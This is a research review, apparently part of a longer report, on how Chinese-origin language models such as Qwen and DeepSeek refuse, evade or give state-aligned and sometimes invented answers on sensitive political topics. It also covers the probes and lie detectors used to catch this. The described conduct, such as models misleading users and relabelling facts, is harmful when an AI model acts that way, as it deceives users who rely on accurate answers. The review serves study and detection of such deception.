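These judgements could rest partly on recognizing official rhetoric rather than on checking facts. The models can recognize censorship, because when Casademunt and colleagues gave them an example of a censored exchange, they often wrote more examples, each with an evasive reply and an accurate one. But writing the accurate reply requires knowledge of the facts, however the models recognize the evasive one.

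Truth probes give weaker support. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on pairs of identical true statements, one after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes classified the political replies with a balanced accuracy of 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, their AUROC was only 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The probes may therefore be detecting something other than falsehood in the censored replies, such as a learned policy of misleading the user.

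A detector that works for political falsehoods may also fail on other kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models say things that conflict with what they otherwise state or can do. For example, a model might agree with a mistaken user, deny an ability it has, or protect a client's reputation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

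The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lies. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Some of the failure may come from the labels, about a quarter of which changed when a second model reviewed them. Simply asking a large model worked much better, and Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. As with the censored models, the answers were more accurate when the question was about another AI's behavior.

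### Fewer refusals without more truth

Removing refusal from the two Qwen3 models did not remove falsehood, which suggests that the two behaviors do not come from a single mechanism. Casademunt and colleagues tested versions of both models with the refusal direction removed, which brought refusals below 1%. The share of replies that contradicted a fact fell from 36.6% to 23.4% in Qwen3-32B but rose from 45.4% to 57.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The smaller model also mentioned more true facts than before, so its contradictions may have risen partly because its replies contained more claims.

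A prompt telling Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a neutral and accurate encyclopedia doubled its refusal rate to 35.4%, while the share of replies that contradicted a fact fell to 36.2%. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that models trained to stop refusing could still give state-approved answers, which also suggests that refusing and stating falsehoods are partly separable.

Suppressing censorship inside a model can also damage its knowledge. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed the direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that separates politically sensitive questions from others. The model stopped refusing, but 39% of its replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank reports that other models answered accurately after the same treatment, but they had often done so before it, and accurate replies rose only from 15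 to 17 out of 32.

Frank also compared successive versions of Qwen, as did Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Frank gave text models 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely each answer followed the official narrative. Yang and colleagues mostly asked models in Chinese and English to describe politically sensitive images, and counted the replies that advanced the official narrative.

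| Qwen version | Frank: refusals (%) | Frank: official framing (1–5) | Yang and colleagues: refusals (%) | Yang and colleagues: official framing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2 | 4.33 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 | 25 | 4.83 | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.6 | 33.0 |

Both studies conclude that Qwen has moved from refusing towards answering in the state's terms. The larger study, with 2,412 replies per version, gives fairly convincing evidence that official framing increased, though the versions also differ in size and design. The fall in refusals is less clear, because Frank's percentages represent one, four and zero refusals, and the rate in the image study rose again in the latest version.

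Both studies also rely on language models to judge framing, and these models can err in either direction. In one of Frank's checks, the judge labelled 43 replies as politically evasive, but a human agreed with only 14 of those labels. The main judge in the image study missed more than half of the official framing that human experts found.

Replies can use official framing without being factually wrong. Human reviewers labelled 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese replies as propaganda but only 22% as factually wrong. Still, official framing and falsehood often occur together. In the image study, 57% of the replies with official framing that failed the accuracy check had invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of other failed replies. One reply with official framing relabelled a detention facility as a "vocational skills education and training center".

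Newer models still refuse many requests about China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares English requests about China with requests about other countries. Qwen3.8 Max refused 70.8% of the requests about China and 12.5% of the others, while Kimi K2.6 refused 84.7% and 11.1%. Yet an online summary of the testbed, also titled *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reports high honesty scores for Kimi models. Differences between model versions may explain some of this contrast, but the kind of request probably matters too.

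Models that refuse more aren't consistently more or less accurate. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and was completely inaccurate 8% of the time. DeepSeek refused 36% of the time and was completely inaccurate 22% of the time, while ChatGLM refused 10% of the time and was completely inaccurate 8% of the time. Models from outside China refused at most 3% of the time and were completely inaccurate 6% to 10% of the time. "Completely inaccurate" includes answers that leave out the main point and answers that make things up, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

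The language of a question can change how a model responds even when its knowledge is the same. GLM-Z1, one of the models Frank tested, answered all 32 sensitive prompts in English accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused 3 of 16. In the image study, Chinese prompts produced official framing in 16.0% of replies and English prompts in 5.9%, while refusals were slightly less common in Chinese. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a similar gap from a US government evaluation, in which DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party talking points in 12% of Chinese replies and 5% of English ones.

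### Honesty on other subjects

Censored answers seem to spread little beyond the censored subjects. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with one about a comparable event elsewhere, matching Tiananmen, for example, with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. All nine models were neutral about the comparable events, including those that gave the most extreme official answers about China. In the image study, Chinese models' rate of official framing was 18.4% on sensitive images but 3.5% on political images that the authorities allow. Pan and Xu likewise found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive topics.

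This differs from emergent misalignment, perhaps because the developers also train these models on many good answers on other subjects. As in the experiments with mixed data, those answers may teach a model to limit the bad behaviour to cases where a political subject or the Chinese language cues it.

But a neutral account of Kent State is a limited test of honesty. No published study appears to have tested whether censorship makes a model more likely to lie under pressure or mislead users on unrelated matters. The study of gender guesses, which reused questions from this testbed, looked instead at whether unrelated falsehoods affect political answers.

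It is also unclear how the models learned their false answers, because the developers have not published the training data. It might include scripted falsehoods, rewards for approved answers, or simply a large amount of official text. Official text can have some effect even when nobody intends to censor. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's view when the questions were in Chinese. In the image study, official framing from non-Chinese models rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. A model that absorbed a claim from such text may believe it, at least when working in Chinese, and would then be inaccurate rather than dishonest.

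Casademunt and colleagues use GPT-4.1 mini as a reference, but it differs from Qwen3 in far more than censorship. They also tested a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from R1. It stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did, possibly because Llama was uncensored to begin with. But the R1 outputs may also have included little about politics, so the result is weak evidence about how false answers pass from one model to another. A matched control would be a copy of Qwen3 trained identically except for the political answers, and probably only Alibaba could make one.
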